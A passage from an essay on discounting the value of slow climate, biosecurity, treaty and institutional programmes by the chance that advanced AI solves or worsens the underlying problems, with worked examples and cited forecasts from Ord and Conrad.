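Another invented example shows how large the discount might be. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and a programme cuts that risk by a tenth for 50 years. It lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points a year, or about 0.5 points in all. After 10 years, AI has a chance p of removing the political obstacle for good, and the programme then adds nothing. The share of its value that remains is

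[10 + 40 × (1 − p)] / 50

If there is a 50% chance that AI will solve the problem after 10 years, the programme keeps 60% of its value. If the chance is 90%, it keeps 28%. Even if AI were certain to solve the problem after 10 years, the programme would keep 20% of its value because of the protection it gave during those years.

p is easy to overestimate because AI has to arrive in time and then get past the obstacle. If it has an 80% chance of arriving in time and then a 40% chance of getting past the obstacle, p is 32%, and about 74% of the value remains.

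Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) thinks there is an even chance by 2038 of AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) thinks it very plausible that there is at least a 50% chance of advanced AI within one to six years.

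The discount also depends on when the benefits come:

| Programme | Value left if p is 50% | Value left if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Works at once, for 15 years | 83% | 70% |
| Works at once, for 50 years | 60% | 28% |
| Takes 10 years to set up, then works for 50 years | 50% | 10% |

Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, then after accounting for AI it would still be their best option about half the time.

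One of Ord's readers thinks most people should still plan for AI to arrive soon. This reader sees a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years, and expects work to have more influence if AI comes early. Plans for an early arrival should also remain fairly useful if AI comes late, while plans for a late arrival adapt less well.

### Which work keeps its value?

Research that AI will soon do better loses the most value. Suppose a team spends ten years looking for a cheaper material to capture carbon dioxide, and there is a 90% chance that by the end of that time an AI could find one in a week. The project keeps about 10% of its value, as in the last row of the table. According to *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, conventional research will not solve hard problems such as the misuse of AI if transformative AI arrives within a decade.

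Some research is still worth doing. A study that improves next year's flu vaccine helps people before AI can replace that kind of research. Clatterbuck and her co-author also expect that even superintelligent AI may at first depend on data that people provide, and nobody can collect some of those data later. If no instrument records how an ice sheet moves in 2027, AI won't be able to measure that movement afterward.

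Coalitions, treaties and agencies should keep more of their value, because advice can't quickly create the consent and working relationships they need. An AI could draft the law for a new outbreak agency overnight, but the agency would still need a budget, legal powers, and staff whom hospitals know and trust. If AI has a 20% chance of making a treaty unnecessary, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate keeps 80% of its expected value. This is also a reason to preserve existing institutions, since an agency that already works protects people immediately.

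AI could make some of this work more valuable. Conrad, who funds work on alternatives to meat, suggests that if AI speeds up research on meat grown from cells, policy and regulatory work on it becomes more important. Similarly, the faster AI can design vaccines, the more it will matter whether governments have arranged trials, approvals and purchasing in advance. An existing coalition can also use an opportunity to change policy that would pass before a new coalition could form.

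However, political work closely tied to present conditions may not last. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different leaders will probably be in power, and perhaps different companies will be ahead in AI. A campaign built around one senator could be useless by then, while an inspectorate with its own staff has a better chance of surviving.

Conrad advises people who fund other causes to look for projects that would still be worthwhile if advanced AI came soon. Conrad says many climate and global health funders failed to prepare for a Trump victory in 2024, although it was about 50% likely, and that his return led to deep cuts in foreign aid and clean-energy subsidies. A reader found it strange that someone who expected advanced AI so soon would not consider working on it instead. Conrad had been considering it. Conrad replied that experienced funders have an advantage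 in their own field, but admitted that staying there might be a form of denial.

### Acting before AI raises the danger

The calculations so far include only the chance that AI solves the problem, which would reduce the value of a programme. AI could also make the problem worse, which could make the programme more valuable. Clatterbuck's example is making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons. She thinks this might be a good bet now but not a great one, because lack of knowledge is the main thing that stops people from making such weapons. If AI supplied the knowledge, restricting the ingredients would matter much more.

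DNA screening is a restriction of this kind. Suppose the yearly risk in the 50-year example triples after 10 years unless AI removes the obstacle, and the programme still cuts it by a tenth. If p is 50%, the programme's value is

(10 + 40 × 0.5 × 3) / 50 = 140%

of what it would have been without AI. The prospect of AI would then be a reason to spend more on it. If p is 90%, the figure is 44%. Screening might do worse than this if AI also helped buyers disguise dangerous orders, so the software would have to improve as well.

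A law that takes effect after the danger has risen leaves people exposed in the meantime. Negotiating a US screening law that covers private buyers, for example, could easily take longer than AI takes to make the missing knowledge available.

A similar but weaker argument supports arms control. AI might help a country track another's missile submarines or build better missile defences, and a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might strike first. Limits may be easier to agree on before anyone knows which side will gain, because the side that pulls ahead will have less reason to accept them. But governments may refuse to limit weapons while they don't know how much they will need them.

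Early action on climate change matters because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A tonne that a power station emits this year will keep warming the planet after AI has made clean energy cheap, unless someone pays to remove it.

One reader of the article suggested spending more on AI, less on slow projects in climate, poverty and animal welfare, and about the same on nuclear and pandemic risks, which AI could increase. This reader believed that funding for threats to human survival other than AI had fallen dramatically. Clatterbuck thought the suggestion could be sensible, but warned that if donors put all such threats in one category and hold its budget steady, every extra euro for AI is taken from the others.
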